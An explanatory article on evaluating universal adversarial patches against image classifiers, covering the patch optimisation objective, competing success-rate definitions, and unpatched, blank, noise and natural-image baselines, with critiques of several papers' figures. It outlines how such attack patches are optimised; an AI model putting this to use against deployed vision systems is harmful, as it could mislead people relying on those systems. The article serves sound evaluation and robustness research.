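# Choosing baselines for judging universal adversarial patches on image classifiers

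## What is a universal adversarial patch, and why does its score need a baseline?

A universal adversarial patch is a small picture that makes an image classifier output a class the attacker has chosen, almost regardless of what else is in the photograph. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) introduced the attack in *Adversarial Patch* with a printed sticker. When they placed it on a table beside a banana and a notebook, the classifier's output changed from banana to toaster. Earlier attacks mostly changed the pixels of one image by amounts too small to see, and the attacker had to compute a new change for every image. A patch is plainly visible, but the attacker only has to compute it once and can then publish it for anyone to print, without knowing the lighting, the camera angle or the other objects in the scenes where it will be used.

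Researchers score a patch by pasting it into many test photographs, the source images, and recording how strongly or how often the classifier reports the chosen class, the target class. The score also depends on factors such as the photographs, the classifier and the size of the pasted area. A baseline is any other condition that supplies a score for comparison, such as the same photographs with nothing pasted in. What a baseline can isolate depends on how the classifier computes its outputs and what the attacker optimises.

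### From pixels to probabilities

Most of the work on these patches uses classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 object classes such as "banana", "cup" and "soap dispenser". A photograph enters the classifier as a block of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. At 224 × 224 pixels, the resolution in Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-Patch*, a benchmark built from ready-made patches, that comes to 150,528 numbers. The network turns them into 1,000 raw scores, called logits, one per class. A last step, the softmax function, converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_{1000}$ into probabilities:

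$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{1000} e^{z_j}}$$

The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) lists three properties of this function: every output is positive, the outputs sum to one, and a larger logit gives a larger probability. Even a photograph with no toaster in it therefore receives some toaster probability, and because the total is fixed, any increase in that probability leaves less for the other classes.

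An example with three classes instead of 1,000 shows this competition. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a patch raises the third logit from 0 to 4 and leaves the other two unchanged, the probabilities become about 0.11, 0.04 and 0.84. The evidence for the first class is as strong as before, but the classifier now predicts the third. A patch can therefore change the prediction without hiding the object in the photograph, as long as it raises another class's logit high enough.

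The classifier's top prediction is the class with the largest probability. The target confidence is the probability that the classifier gives to the target class. "Confidence" is the usual word for a softmax output, but predictions made with 0.84 confidence are not necessarily right 84 percent of the time.

### Pasting the patch

Brown and colleagues describe the pasting with an operator $A(p, x, l, t)$. It takes a patch $p$, an image $x$, a location $l$ and a transformation $t$, such as a rotation or a change of scale. It first transforms the patch and then places the result in the image at the location. Pintor and colleagues write out the arithmetic with a mask $\mu$, an array of the same size as the image that holds ones where the patch goes and zeros everywhere else. In a notation that joins the two papers,

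$$A(p, x, l, t) = (1 - \mu) \odot x + \mu \odot p_{t,l}$$

where $p_{t,l}$ is the patch after it has been turned, scaled and moved into place, and $\odot$ multiplies the arrays entry by entry. Outside the patch the original pixel survives. Inside it, the patch pixel replaces the original completely.

Because a pasted patch replaces part of the image, it both adds new content and hides what was underneath. If it hides a dog's head, the classifier may stop predicting "dog" for reasons unrelated to the attacker's optimisation.

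The ranges of the random transformations differ from paper to paper. Pintor and colleagues rotate the patch by up to 22.5 degrees in either direction and shift it by up to 68 pixels from the centre along each axis, which keeps it clear of the image's border. They fix its size at 50 × 50 pixels, about 5 percent of the image. Brown and colleagues also vary the scale.

### What the attacker optimises

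Brown and colleagues look for the patch $p$ that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log q\big(A(p, x, l, t)\big)\big]$$

Here $q(\cdot)$ is the target confidence on the patched image, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training images $x$ from a set $X$, random transformations $t$ from a range $T$ and random locations $l$ from a range $L$. The formula selects the patch whose log target confidence is highest on average.

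Averaging over the images $X$ makes the patch universal. A patch that relied on a particular background would do badly on most of the other images, so the optimisation favours patterns that work regardless of the scene. The set of training images can be very small. Pintor and colleagues use 20 images for each patch, all from different classes, and leave out images of the target class because those don't need a patch to count as that class.

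Averaging over transformations $T$ makes the patch tolerate being turned or resized, which matters because an attacker can't control the angle or distance from which a camera sees it. Averaging over locations $L$ makes it tolerate changes in position. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) first optimised a square of noise for a single image and location. Moving the square by one pixel was enough for the classifier to return to the original class, and the noise also failed on other images unless a border of the original image was moved with it. When they instead drew a new image and location at random for each optimisation step, the resulting noise worked across images and locations.

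Because of the logarithm, the objective rewards progress on hard images far more than further gains on easy ones. Raising the target confidence on one image from 0.90 to 0.99 adds about 0.1 to the log-probability. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.001 on another adds 2.3, even though the classifier will still predict a different class. The objective also differs from both scores that papers report, so the patch that maximizes it can still do worse than another patch on the reported measure.

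The attacker can't compute the average exactly, so they sample images, transformations and locations, calculate how the loss would change with each pixel of the patch, and adjust the pixels step by step. Pintor and colleagues minimise the cross-entropy loss, which the lecture notes *Machine Learning* (2025) define as the negative logarithm of the probability of the desired class. Minimising this loss is the same as maximising the log-probability above. They also sum the loss over three classifiers, hoping the patch will also work on others.

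Later attacks keep the averages and change what the attacker adjusts. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, 2021) adjusts the internal activations of an image generator instead of raw pixels. It also adds terms to the loss that steer the patch towards looking like an ordinary object outside the target class. *Sparse-RS* (2020) replaces the gradient with random search, for an attacker who can query the classifier but cannot see its internals.

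### Two kinds of attack and two kinds of score

The attack described so far is targeted, which means the attacker wants the classifier to predict one chosen class. In an untargeted attack, any wrong prediction will do. Pintor and colleagues note that the same formula covers untargeted attacks if the attacker replaces the target label with the true label and reverses the sign of the loss, so that the optimisation makes the classifier less likely to predict the true class. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) defines the success rate of a targeted attack as the percentage of samples that the classifier assigns to the chosen class, and the success rate of an untargeted attack as the percentage that it misclassifies.

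The untargeted success rate calls for more suspicion than the targeted one. Classifiers make mistakes on clean photographs, and covering part of an object produces more of them, so the untargeted rate includes some errors that the patch's pattern didn't cause. A classifier is much less likely to choose one particular class out of 1,000 by accident, though this does happen when the photograph already contains something like the target.

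For targeted attacks, papers mostly report one of two numbers. The mean target confidence averages the softmax probability of the target class over the patched images. The targeted success rate is the share of patched images for which the target class is the top prediction. They can rank two patches in opposite orders. Take ten photographs and two patches:

- Patch A gives the target class a confidence of 0.40 on all ten, and no other class exceeds 0.30. Its mean target confidence is 0.40 and its targeted success rate is 100 percent.
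- Patch B gives the target class 0.98 on five photographs and 0.02 on the other five, where some other class wins. Its mean target confidence is 0.50 and its targeted success rate is 50 percent.

Patch B is stronger when measured by confidence, while patch A is stronger when measured by success rate, and both rankings are valid. The ranking by success rate also depends on what counts as a success. Karmon and colleagues count how often the prediction changes from the original class, how often the target class is the top prediction, and, most strictly, how often the target confidence reaches 0.9. At 0.9, patch A never succeeds and patch B succeeds half the time, so B also has the higher success rate.

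The share of images with target confidence above 0.5 is a lower bound on the targeted success rate, because a class with confidence above 0.5 must be the top prediction. Casper and colleagues use this bound to interpret a plot in which each point is one patch's mean confidence over 100 source images. Strictly, the argument holds for single images, not for means. A patch with confidence 1 on 55 images and 0 on the other 45 has a mean of 0.55 but still fails on 45 images.

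Papers define "success rate" differently. Pintor and colleagues report it for the top 1, top 5 and top 10 predictions, and under the looser versions a patch succeeds if the target class appears anywhere in the top five or ten. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (2022), which pastes natural images into other natural images, subtracts the rate at which the unpatched images already counted as the target class, so its figures are not equivalent to raw success rates from other papers.

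### Why the score alone does not settle strength

Suppose a patch has a targeted success rate of 40 percent. Is it a strong patch? The word "universal" offers no help. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, define a targeted universal perturbation as a single change $\delta$ for which

$$\Pr_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[C(x + \delta) = t\right] = \rho$$

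where $C$ is the classifier's prediction, $t$ the target class, $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution of images and $\rho$ the attack success rate. In a footnote they add that no natural cutoff for $\rho$ separates universal perturbations from the rest, and that the line depends on context. They study faint changes spread over the whole image, but the point carries over to patches unaltered. Their own main experiments show how much context can matter. They use ten classes, so a success rate of 10 percent is what chance would give. With 1,000 equally likely classes, chance would give 0.1 percent, and 10 percent would be a hundred times that.

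A patch's score depends on more than the number of classes. *IAP* (2025) tests patches of 84 × 84 pixels, 14 percent of the image, on 1,000 photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, one from each class. Casper and colleagues restrict their patches to a sixteenth of the image. Brown and colleagues score some patches on the classifiers used to train them and others on a classifier kept out of training. The same score would mean something different in each of these settings. Viewing conditions also matter. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) keeps a patch fixed on an object in a reconstructed scene and scores it separately by distance and angle, because a patch's success from one favourable view is little evidence of how it performs from others. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reuses the patches of Pintor and colleagues and reports a mean attack success rate over several target classes.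 Such an average can hide the difference between a patch that works very well and one that hardly works.

A baseline deals with this by running a second condition through the same set-up. Whatever the two conditions share cannot explain a difference between their scores. The usual baselines differ in how much they share with the attack:

| Baseline | What it holds fixed | What it lets vary |
|---|---|---|
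| Unpatched: the source images with nothing pasted in | Source images, classifier, target class | Everything the patch brings: covered pixels, a pasted edge, the patch's content |
| Blank or noise patch | The above, plus the patch's size, location, rotation and scale | All content in the patch, whether natural or optimised |
| Random natural crop: a piece of an arbitrary photograph | The above, plus the presence of natural image content | Whether the content relates to the target class, and whether anyone optimised it |
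| Natural target-class patch: an ordinary picture of the target class, shrunk or cropped | The above, plus a depiction of the target class | Whether anyone optimised the patch to attack |
| Rival attack: a patch from another method | Source images, classifier, target class, pasting, and the fact of optimisation | The method of optimisation |

Every row except the first has something pasted into the image, and the middle three use control patches, which nobody has optimised to attack. From the first row to the fourth, each baseline rules out one more explanation for a high score besides the attack itself. An attack might score higher than the unpatched images just because it covers the object. A blank patch of the same size covers just as much, so an advantage over it must come from what the patch contains. The natural target-class patch is the most demanding of the three controls, because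 "toaster" is a reasonable label for an image that contains a picture of a toaster. Brown and colleagues used that picture as their control.

Comparing two attacks shows which one makes the better patch, but the two can differ clearly even when neither patch does more than an ordinary picture would. Only a control patch can rule that out.

The middle column of the table is a requirement that experimenters can easily miss. If the toaster picture is smaller than the attack patch, or always sits in a corner while the attack patch can appear anywhere, the difference in scores reflects size or position as well as optimisation. Brown and colleagues rescale their patches and insert them at random locations, using a separate set of 400 test images for each patch size. *Sparse-RS* compares its patches with those of rival methods at the same size, 50 × 50 pixels.

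## How much of the effect was there before the patch was added?

The unpatched baseline is the easiest comparison to run because it needs no second patch. The experimenter runs the classifier on a source image, pastes the patch into the same image, runs the classifier again and compares the two outputs. Both runs use the same photographs, so neither starts with harder images or more examples of the patch's target class, such as toasters.

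### The gain in confidence and the gain in success

Let $q(x_i)$ be the target confidence on source image $x_i$, and $q(x_i')$ the target confidence on the patched version $x_i' = A(p, x_i, l_i, t_i)$. Over $N$ images, the gain in target confidence is

$$\Delta_{\text{conf}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[q(x_i') - q(x_i)\big]$$

For targeted success, let $s_i$ equal 1 if the target class is the top prediction on the unpatched image and 0 if it is not, and let $s_i'$ record the same thing for the patched image. The gain in targeted success is

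$$\Delta_{\text{succ}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i' - s_i) = \frac{n_{\text{in}} - n_{\text{out}}}{N}$$

where $n_{\text{in}}$ is the number of images whose top prediction changes to the target class, and $n_{\text{out}}$ the number whose top prediction changes away from it. An attack can produce some of the latter, for instance when the patch covers the very toaster that made the classifier predict "toaster".

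Both gains equal the patched average minus the unpatched average, so the two averages are enough to compute them. But keeping each image's patched and unpatched results paired usually makes the estimate more precise. An image that is hard for the classifier without the patch tends to be hard with it too, and the subtraction cancels that shared difficulty. The pairs also show which images' results changed.

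Subtracting the success rate on clean images usually changes the score little for a targeted attack on a classifier with 1,000 classes. It changes the score much more for an untargeted attack, whose raw score includes the classifier's ordinary errors. Some papers report the change from clean to patched images next to the success rate. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026), which tests a universal patch on vision-language models (models that take both images and text) adapted to infrared images, reports how far the scores fall when the patch is added.

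### Which images stay in the denominator

Suppose a classifier labels 780 of 1,000 photographs correctly and 220 incorrectly. After someone pastes in an untargeted patch, 500 of the 780 become wrong. Of the 220 that were already wrong, 200 stay wrong and 20 happen to become right. The same experiment then supports three different figures:

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| All wrong predictions after the attack, divided by all images | 700 / 1,000 = 70% |
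| The same, minus the error rate without the patch | 70 − 22 = 48 points |
| Newly wrong predictions, divided by the images that were right before | 500 / 780 = 64% |

A patch that changed nothing would score 22 percent on the first calculation and zero on the other two, so the 70 percent doesn't measure the patch's effect.

Many papers use the last calculation. *SAIPAS* (2025), on attacks against radar image classifiers, defines its "fooling rate" as the share of correctly classified images that become misclassified under the attack. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) also divides by the number of images classified correctly without a patch, separately for each patch position. *IAP* gets the same result by testing only on correctly classified photographs.

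Subtracting the failure rate measured without the patch makes strong attacks on weak classifiers look mediocre. If a classifier already fails on 40 percent of the images, a patch can gain at most 60 points, even if it makes the classifier fail on all the rest. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) raise this objection for models that locate people in photographs. They argue that the raw success rate can overstate a patch's effect, while subtracting a control's failure rate can understate it when the control causes many failures. They therefore count only the images in which the model still finds the person when a plain grey square is placed like the attack patch.

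Excluding images also has drawbacks. The conditional rate counts only correct predictions that become wrong, so it ignores the 20 photographs that the patch in the example corrected. If a trivial alteration made ten correct predictions wrong and ten wrong predictions correct, the gain would be zero but the conditional rate would be 1.3 percent. Exclusion also gives each model a different test set. One model that Liang and colleagues tested on 999 street photographs found the person under the grey square in only 305. Its conditional rate describes those 305 images, which are presumably the easier ones, and is hard to compare with the rate of a model that kept most of the 999.

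Targeted attacks also require a decision about how to count images that the classifier already assigns to the target class. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 1,000 photographs divided equally among ten classes, so that 100 start in the target class. A patch moves 270 of the other 900 into the target class and leaves the original 100 there. The raw targeted success rate is 37 percent, the gain over the unpatched rate is 27 percentage points, and the success rate among the 900 photographs that did not start in the target class is 30 percent. With 1,000 equally common classes, only one photograph would start in the target class, and the three figures would be nearly equal.

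*InfraPatch* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies small grey patches optimised separately for each infrared-style image. It counts a classification image as valid only if the unpatched prediction is correct and isn't the target. Its formula divides by the valid images alone, but the sentence after it also includes images that already counted as the target in the denominator, and never counts them as successes. In the ten-class example, the formula gives 30 percent and the sentence's wording gives 27. The paper reports success rates between 86 and 100 percent for its ten models. Under that wording, a model could reach 100 percent only if none of its images already counted as the target.

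### Views that are difficult without a patch

The classifier's error rate is not the same under all conditions. An object that it recognises easily from the front may be hard to recognise from a steep angle or a long way off, with nothing stuck to it. A patch that fails completely at that angle can still collect a high untargeted success rate there. Yuan and Zhang, who measure fixed patches in reconstructed scenes, deal with this by reporting two quantities. For a group $V$ of $n$ views, such as all those within a range of distances and angles, the attack success rate is

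$$R_m(V) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{v \in V} s_m(v)$$

where $m$ is the version of the scene, with or without the patch, and $s_m(v)$ equals 1 when the model's output for view $v$ counts as a success for the attack and 0 when it doesn't. A view here is one viewing condition in one scene, so a group can span several scenes. The attack gain is the difference between the two versions:

$$G(V) = R_{\text{patched}}(V) - R_{\text{unpatched}}(V)$$

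Suppose a classifier fails on 5 percent of frontal views without the patch and 65 percent with it, and on 50 percent of steep views without the patch and 70 percent with it. The patch raises the failure rate by 60 points on frontal views and 20 points on steep views, even though the raw rate makes it look slightly more effective on steep views. Part of the difference in gains arises because the failure rate on steep views could rise by only 50 points. But if every view that failed without the patch also failed with it, the patch also broke a smaller share of the views that had worked, 40 percent of the steep ones compared with 63 percent of the frontal ones.

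To make each scene comparable with and without the patch, Yuan and Zhang reconstruct a real scene in three dimensions from photographs, optimise a patch for one view of it, and fix the patch to the object's surface in the reconstruction. They then render both versions while changing one aspect of the view at a time, such as the camera's tilt or distance. They vary nine aspects, using 91 values for each and three noise variants per value, which gives 2,457 views per scene. They do this for 59 scenes built around single objects and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs.

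The attack gain is plotted as curves, without a table of values. For untargeted attacks on three ImageNet-type classifiers, the gain peaks near the view the patch was optimised for and falls as the camera moves away. For targeted attacks, the main plots show the raw rate, and the gain is plotted in an appendix.

Yuan and Zhang made each of these patches for a single scene, so the patches are not universal in the sense used here. In one experiment, they moved patches to other scenes with the same kind of object, such as from one book to other books. Targeted success fell close to the rate at which the classifier reported the target class without any patch. Without that baseline, a reader could have mistaken the remaining successes for evidence that the patches still worked a little.

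To test how well renderings stand in for real photographs, Yuan and Zhang printed the patches for seven further scenes, attached them to the objects and photographed them, with about 305 images per scene. The targeted success rate was 45.26 percent in the photographs and 45.96 percent in renderings from the same camera positions. The overall rates were close, but the errors were larger at a distance. Beyond three metres and nearly head-on, the rate was 24.70 percent in the photographs and 42.17 percent in the renderings, so Yuan and Zhang concentrate on closer views. Pasting a flat patch into the rendered image did worse at close range. At less than a metre and more than 45 degrees off-centre, the predicted success rate was 59.85 percent, compared with 0.19 percent in the photographs. An unpatched baseline can't correct this kind of error, because it affects only the patched images. The check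 doesn't cover the unpatched images either, because it compares success rates with the patch present, not gains.

### An ImageNet result with an unclear denominator

Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, train a network that turns an ordinary seed picture into an attack patch. They place the patch at the point in the image that Grad-CAM identifies as having the most influence on a class's score. For a 64 × 64 patch and the classifier ViT-B/16, they report 77.90 percent accuracy before the attack and an attack success rate of 99.99 percent. That rate may include the 22.10 percent of images that the classifier already got wrong without the patch.

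The paper doesn't mention excluding images that the classifier already mislabelled without the patch. An appendix defines the attack success rate as the number of patched images with a wrong prediction divided by the total number of images. Under that formula, a patch with no effect would score 22.10 percent, and the real patch adds 77.89 points. If Kazoom and colleagues did exclude the misclassified images, the 99.99 percent applies to the remaining 77.90 percent of the set. The conclusion is almost the same either way. Even if all images were included, at most 0.01 percent of them were still labelled correctly with the patch, so it must have caused errors on more than 99.98 percent of the images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

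The denominator matters much more for their weaker results. In a test with the same 77.90 percent accuracy, they trained the network only to keep the patch similar to the seed picture, with no term rewarding the attack. The success rate at the Grad-CAM position was 42.26 percent. If that rate counts all images, the gain is only about 20 points, and the patch caused errors on roughly 26 percent of the images that had been classified correctly, assuming the earlier errors persisted. If the rate excludes images that were already misclassified, the patch caused errors on 42 percent of the correctly classified images.

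Some of the other figures don't fit the appendix formula. With a 32 × 32 patch in the centre of the image, the success rate against ResNet-50 is 4.75 percent, but the classifier was wrong on 24.91 percent of the images before the patch was added. With a randomly placed patch, the success rate against ViT-B/16 is 2.66 percent, compared with an error rate of 22.05 percent before the patch. Eight of the 36 ImageNet success rates in the main table are lower than the classifier's error rate without a patch. If the ResNet-50 figure came from the formula, the patch would have had to correct at least four fifths of the classifier's mistakes, which isn't plausible.

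One explanation is that Kazoom and colleagues left out the misclassified images without saying so. Another is that the table follows the main text's definition of attack success rate, the share of patched images that the classifier assigns to the target class. A misclassified image seldom lands in one particular class out of 1,000, so the rates could be low even with every image included. The unpatched baseline would then be only about 0.1 percent, and nearly all of the 99.99 percent would be gain. Two different classifiers also have exactly the same pair of results, 22.26 and 7.56 percent, for a randomly placed 32 × 32 patch, which suggests a mistake.

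The near-perfect scores remain valid under each of these readings if the entries are correct. The low and middle scores are hard to compare with other papers without the underlying counts. The same paper's results on German traffic signs largely avoid this problem because the three classifiers were 98.81 to 99.93 percent accurate before the attack.

### Photographs with and without a printed patch

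Casper and colleagues confirmed that the classifier correctly labelled a photograph of each of nine real objects without a patch: a backpack, a banana, a bath towel, a lemon, jeans, a spatula, sunglasses, toilet tissue and a toaster. They generated 100 disguised patches, printed the ten with the highest mean target confidence, and photographed each one next to each object. The mean target confidence over these 90 photographs was 0.312 (standard deviation 0.318).

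Casper and colleagues note that the 90 values aren't independent, since the same ten patches and nine objects recur throughout. With 90 independent values, the standard error of the mean would be about 0.03. If the nine photographs of each patch gave no more information than one, there would effectively be ten values, and the standard error would be about 0.10. The standard deviation across photographs is as large as the mean, for a quantity that can't fall below zero, so the mean of 0.312 is a poor guide to the result for any single photograph.

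Casper and colleagues chose the best ten of their hundred patches before taking the photographs, so lucky photographs couldn't influence the choice. But the 0.312 describes only those ten, and a typical patch from the hundred would probably do worse. They add that the patches lost less than half of their mean effectiveness in the physical world, which implies a digital mean below 0.624 for these ten.

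The unpatched photographs show that the classifier could recognise these objects with that camera and lighting. They also limit the target confidence before the attack, which must be below 0.5 if the correct class is the top prediction and differs from the target. It was probably far lower, but Casper and colleagues report only that the labels were correct, so a reader can't work out the exact gain in confidence.

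A printed patch also adds a sheet of paper with sharp edges, strong colours and a picture to the scene, and the photographer may frame the scene differently to fit it in. Any of these changes could lower the classifier's confidence in the original object and leave more for other classes. Measuring their contribution would require printing a control patch at the same size and photographing it beside the same nine objects. Casper and colleagues report no such control. A printed sheet of noise would test the effect of adding any sheet, and a printed picture of the target class would test whether the optimised patches do better than an ordinary picture.

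The same gap exists in digital tests. Kazoom and colleagues conclude that the patches alone caused the drop in performance, because their traffic-sign classifiers had the same accuracy before every attack. That rules out an unstable classifier, but the drop could still come from the optimised pattern, from covering part of the sign, or from both. Results from Liang and colleagues show how large the effect of covering can be. One of their models, MiniCPM-V 4.6, found the person in 51.1 percent of the 999 street photographs with nothing pasted in, and in 36.6 percent with a plain grey square on the person. Measured against the unpatched photographs, the grey square has a gain of more than 14 points, although it was not optimised to attack anything.

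## What do blank, noise and random patches show?

The grey square that Liang and colleagues placed on people is a control patch without target content, because nothing in it resembles a class that an attacker might aim for. Such a patch can still lower a classifier's accuracy by hiding part of the object and by adding colours, edges or textures that may count as evidence for another class. An attack patch has both effects too, so the accuracy lost under a control patch of the same size and in the same position is an estimate of the damage the attack would do without optimisation.

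### Hidden objects and foreign textures

In their paper on *OASIC*, a method for classifying partly hidden objects, Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026) separated the effect of hiding part of an object from the effect of the covering's texture. They placed irregular masks over photographs of 196 types of car and filled the masks with plain grey or with cut-outs of foliage, smoke or rubble. A classifier trained only on uncovered cars lost more accuracy under foliage and rubble than under smoke or grey. Since the grey hid just as much of the car, the extra loss came from the texture. They also made saliency maps, which mark the regions of an image that most influence the output. Under grey, the marked regions stayed on the visible parts of the car, but under foliage and rubble they often moved onto the covering material.

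The size of the texture effect depends on the texture. *Localizing Occluders with Compositional Convolutional Networks* (2019) gives the accuracy of VGG, an older convolutional network, on vehicles with four kinds of cover. Kortylewski, He and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe these as constant white, random noise, textures, and objects cut out of other pictures. With nothing covered, VGG was right on 99.2 percent of the images. Its accuracy with part of the vehicle covered was as follows:

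| Share of the vehicle covered | White | Noise | Texture | Cut-out object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–40% | 97.9% | 97.9% | 97.6% | 90.3% |
| 40–60% | 91.6% | 90.5% | 89.7% | 68.8% |
| 60–80% | 54.7% | 52.3% | 48.1% | 47.5% |

In the middle row, white causes a drop of 7.6 percentage points and a cut-out object one of 30.4, four times as large. Noise and texture cause only slightly larger drops than white. The gap between white and objects narrows in the bottom row, probably because so little of the vehicle is visible that the type of cover hardly matters. *Learning Robust Object Recognition Using Composed Scenes from Generative Models* (2017) describes the same distinction: a grey rectangle leaves the classifier with incomplete information, while an object in front of the target adds interfering information.

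A patch's position matters as well as its area. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021) measures how much accuracy classifiers lose when the faces in ImageNet photographs are blurred. Across object categories, top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct class is among the five most probable) fell more where the blur took up more of the image (correlation 0.44) and where faces overlapped more of the object (correlation 0.46). For harmonicas, faces overlapped 29 percent of the object's area and top-5 accuracy fell by 8.93 points. Blurring removes less information than a solid patch does, but position should matter for patches too. If the attack patch sits on the object while the control patch mostly lands on background, the control will underestimate how much accuracy is lost just from covering the object.

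### What each kind of control patch matches

A patch of one flat colour hides the same pixels as the attack patch but has no texture, so it comes closest to measuring the effect of covering alone. Classifiers still respond to black or grey pixels, though. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out random 16 × 16 pixel blocks in ImageNet photographs until half of each image was gone. The predictions of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Scattered black blocks look like a crossword, and a single black square presumably looks less like one. But a blank patch might still raise the target confidence on its own if the attacker's target class were "crossword puzzle", so an experimenter should check for this before treating the patch as neutral.

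The choice of colour can matter too. Jain and colleagues used a method that finds the most important regions of an image by masking regions and watching the prediction change. They ran it on ResNet-50 with eight different mask colours, and the resulting sets of regions agreed with each other little more than random sets would. Vision transformers don't need a mask colour, because they process an image as separate blocks and can run with some blocks left out. When Jain and colleagues left blocks out instead of colouring them, the skew towards unrelated classes disappeared. The same technique could measure the effect of hiding an area without filling it with a colour, at least for patches that line up with the blocks.

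Some classifiers tolerate blank patches because of their training. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half the blocks missing, masking changed its predictions much less often. This tolerance may not extend to other kinds of cover. *Combining Compositional Models and Deep Networks For Robust Object Classification under Occlusion* (2019) reports that, on handwritten digits, restricting the covers in training to white masks made a network worse at handling noise and textures. For a network like that, a white control patch would understate the effect of covering part of an image with a patterned patch.

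Random noise fills the same area with fine, high-contrast detail. It tests whether any busy pattern would disturb the classifier, and in the vehicle results it lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 points more than a white patch did. Noise has no larger shapes or parts of objects, so it can't rule out an effect from those.

A random crop of an unrelated photograph contains shapes and parts of objects. The cut-out objects in the table suggest that this is a much harder control to beat, at least when the crop shows something recognisable. Because one crop may show a dog's face and another an empty sky, an experimenter needs to average over many of them. The experimenter also needs to exclude photographs of the target class, or the control will contain target content.

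The remaining option is the attack patch before optimisation, pasted at the same size and in the same places. If the optimiser starts from random pixel values, as in *ImageNet-Patch*, this is a noise patch. If it starts from an ordinary picture, that picture matches the finished patch more closely than noise or an unrelated crop does, because it differs only in what the optimiser changed. Kazoom and colleagues tested something close to this control when they trained their patch generator only to imitate its seed picture.

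### Optimised and random patches in ImageNet-Patch

Pintor and colleagues first posted *ImageNet-Patch* in March 2022 and revised it in January 2025. They optimised ten patches, each for a different target class: soap dispenser, cornet, plate, banana, cup, typewriter keyboard, electric guitar, hair spray, sock and cellular phone. Each patch had to work on three older networks at once, AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet. They pasted every patch, with random rotations and shifts, into the same 5,000 ImageNet photographs, which gave 50,000 patched images. RobustBench, a public benchmark for defences against attacks, also uses these photographs.

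They ran 127 classifiers on these images and gave detailed figures for fifteen, in five groups of three. The averages for each group are:

| Group | Accuracy without a patch | Accuracy with optimised patches | Points lost | Targeted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks used to optimise the patches | 61.3% | 16.5% | 44.8 | 43.2% |
| Standard training | 71.0% | 47.4% | 23.6 | 7.1% |
| Adversarial training | 60.0% | 45.5% | 14.5 | 0.4% |
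| Training on altered images (augmentation) | 67.3% | 43.9% | 23.4 | 5.0% |
| Training on much more data | 79.5% | 66.9% | 12.6 | 4.7% |

The averages hide some large differences within groups. In the augmentation group, one model fell from 56.6 to 19.1 percent and another from 76.9 to 63.2.

On networks that weren't used to optimise the patches, most of the accuracy loss was untargeted. MobileNet, one of the standard models, lost 19.6 points of accuracy but predicted the target class for only 1.7 percent of the patched images. At least 17.9 points of its loss must therefore have come from images assigned to other wrong classes. The patches did raise the target class's rank even when it wasn't the top prediction. For the standard group, the target was the top prediction on 7.1 percent of patched images and among the top ten on 35.0 percent.

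Pintor and colleagues repeated the accuracy test on all 127 classifiers with randomly generated patches. They plotted each model's accuracy with a patch against its accuracy without one and fitted a straight line. For random patches, the relation was close to linear, so a model's clean accuracy predicted its accuracy with a random patch well.

The straight line shows that random patches affect models in a regular way that depends little on how developers built or trained them. A model that does better on clean photographs also does better when a random patch covers a twentieth of the image. The loss can still be substantial, because the relation would be perfectly linear even if every model lost 10 points, or if every model lost a fifth of its accuracy.

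Optimised patches weakened this relation, with a lower correlation and models further from the fitted line. Among the fifteen models, the augmentation model with 56.6 percent clean accuracy fell to 19.1 percent under the optimised patches, while an adversarially trained model with 53.5 percent fell only to 38.5 percent, although clean accuracy predicts similar results for the two. As a group, the adversarially trained models lost less accuracy than the line predicts and lay outside its 95 percent confidence band. The models trained on more data also departed from the line, but by much less.

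Both plots use the same classifiers, so the difference between them is good evidence that the optimised pattern matters. If the patches worked only by covering part of the image, the plots should have looked alike. However, the correlation is across the whole pool of models, so it doesn't show how large the effect is on any one of them.

### Why did the adversarially trained models lose accuracy?

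Adversarial training means training a classifier on images that an attack has altered, usually by changes too faint to see. The three adversarially trained models in the detailed results lost between 13.0 and 15.5 points under the optimised patches, but they classified only 0.3 to 0.5 percent of the images as the target class. Pintor and colleagues describe the loss as similar to that of the standard models, but in their figures it is clearly smaller, averaging 14.5 points compared with 23.6. They conclude that adversarial patches can make these models misclassify images, but can't make them choose the target class.

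The second half of that conclusion needs qualifying because Pintor and colleagues optimised the patches on three other networks. They note that attacking each model directly would measure its robustness more accurately. A targeted success rate near zero shows only that these patches didn't transfer, and patches optimised on the adversarially trained models might do better.

The first half depends on a control. Let $C$ be a model's accuracy without a patch, $R_{\text{rand}}$ its accuracy with random patches and $R_{\text{opt}}$ its accuracy with optimised patches. The total loss then splits into two parts:

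$$C - R_{\text{opt}} = (C - R_{\text{rand}}) + (R_{\text{rand}} - R_{\text{opt}})$$

The first bracket is the loss from covering part of the image with a meaningless texture, and the second is the additional loss from the optimised pattern. For the adversarially trained group, $C$ is 60.0 percent and $R_{\text{opt}}$ is 45.5 percent, so the total loss is 14.5 points. If random patches left these models at 58 percent, covering part of the image with a meaningless texture would account for 2 of those points and the optimised pattern for the other 12.5. If random patches left them at 46 percent, the optimised pattern would account for only half a point, and it would be misleading to call the models vulnerable to adversarial patches because they would be vulnerable to patches of any kind.

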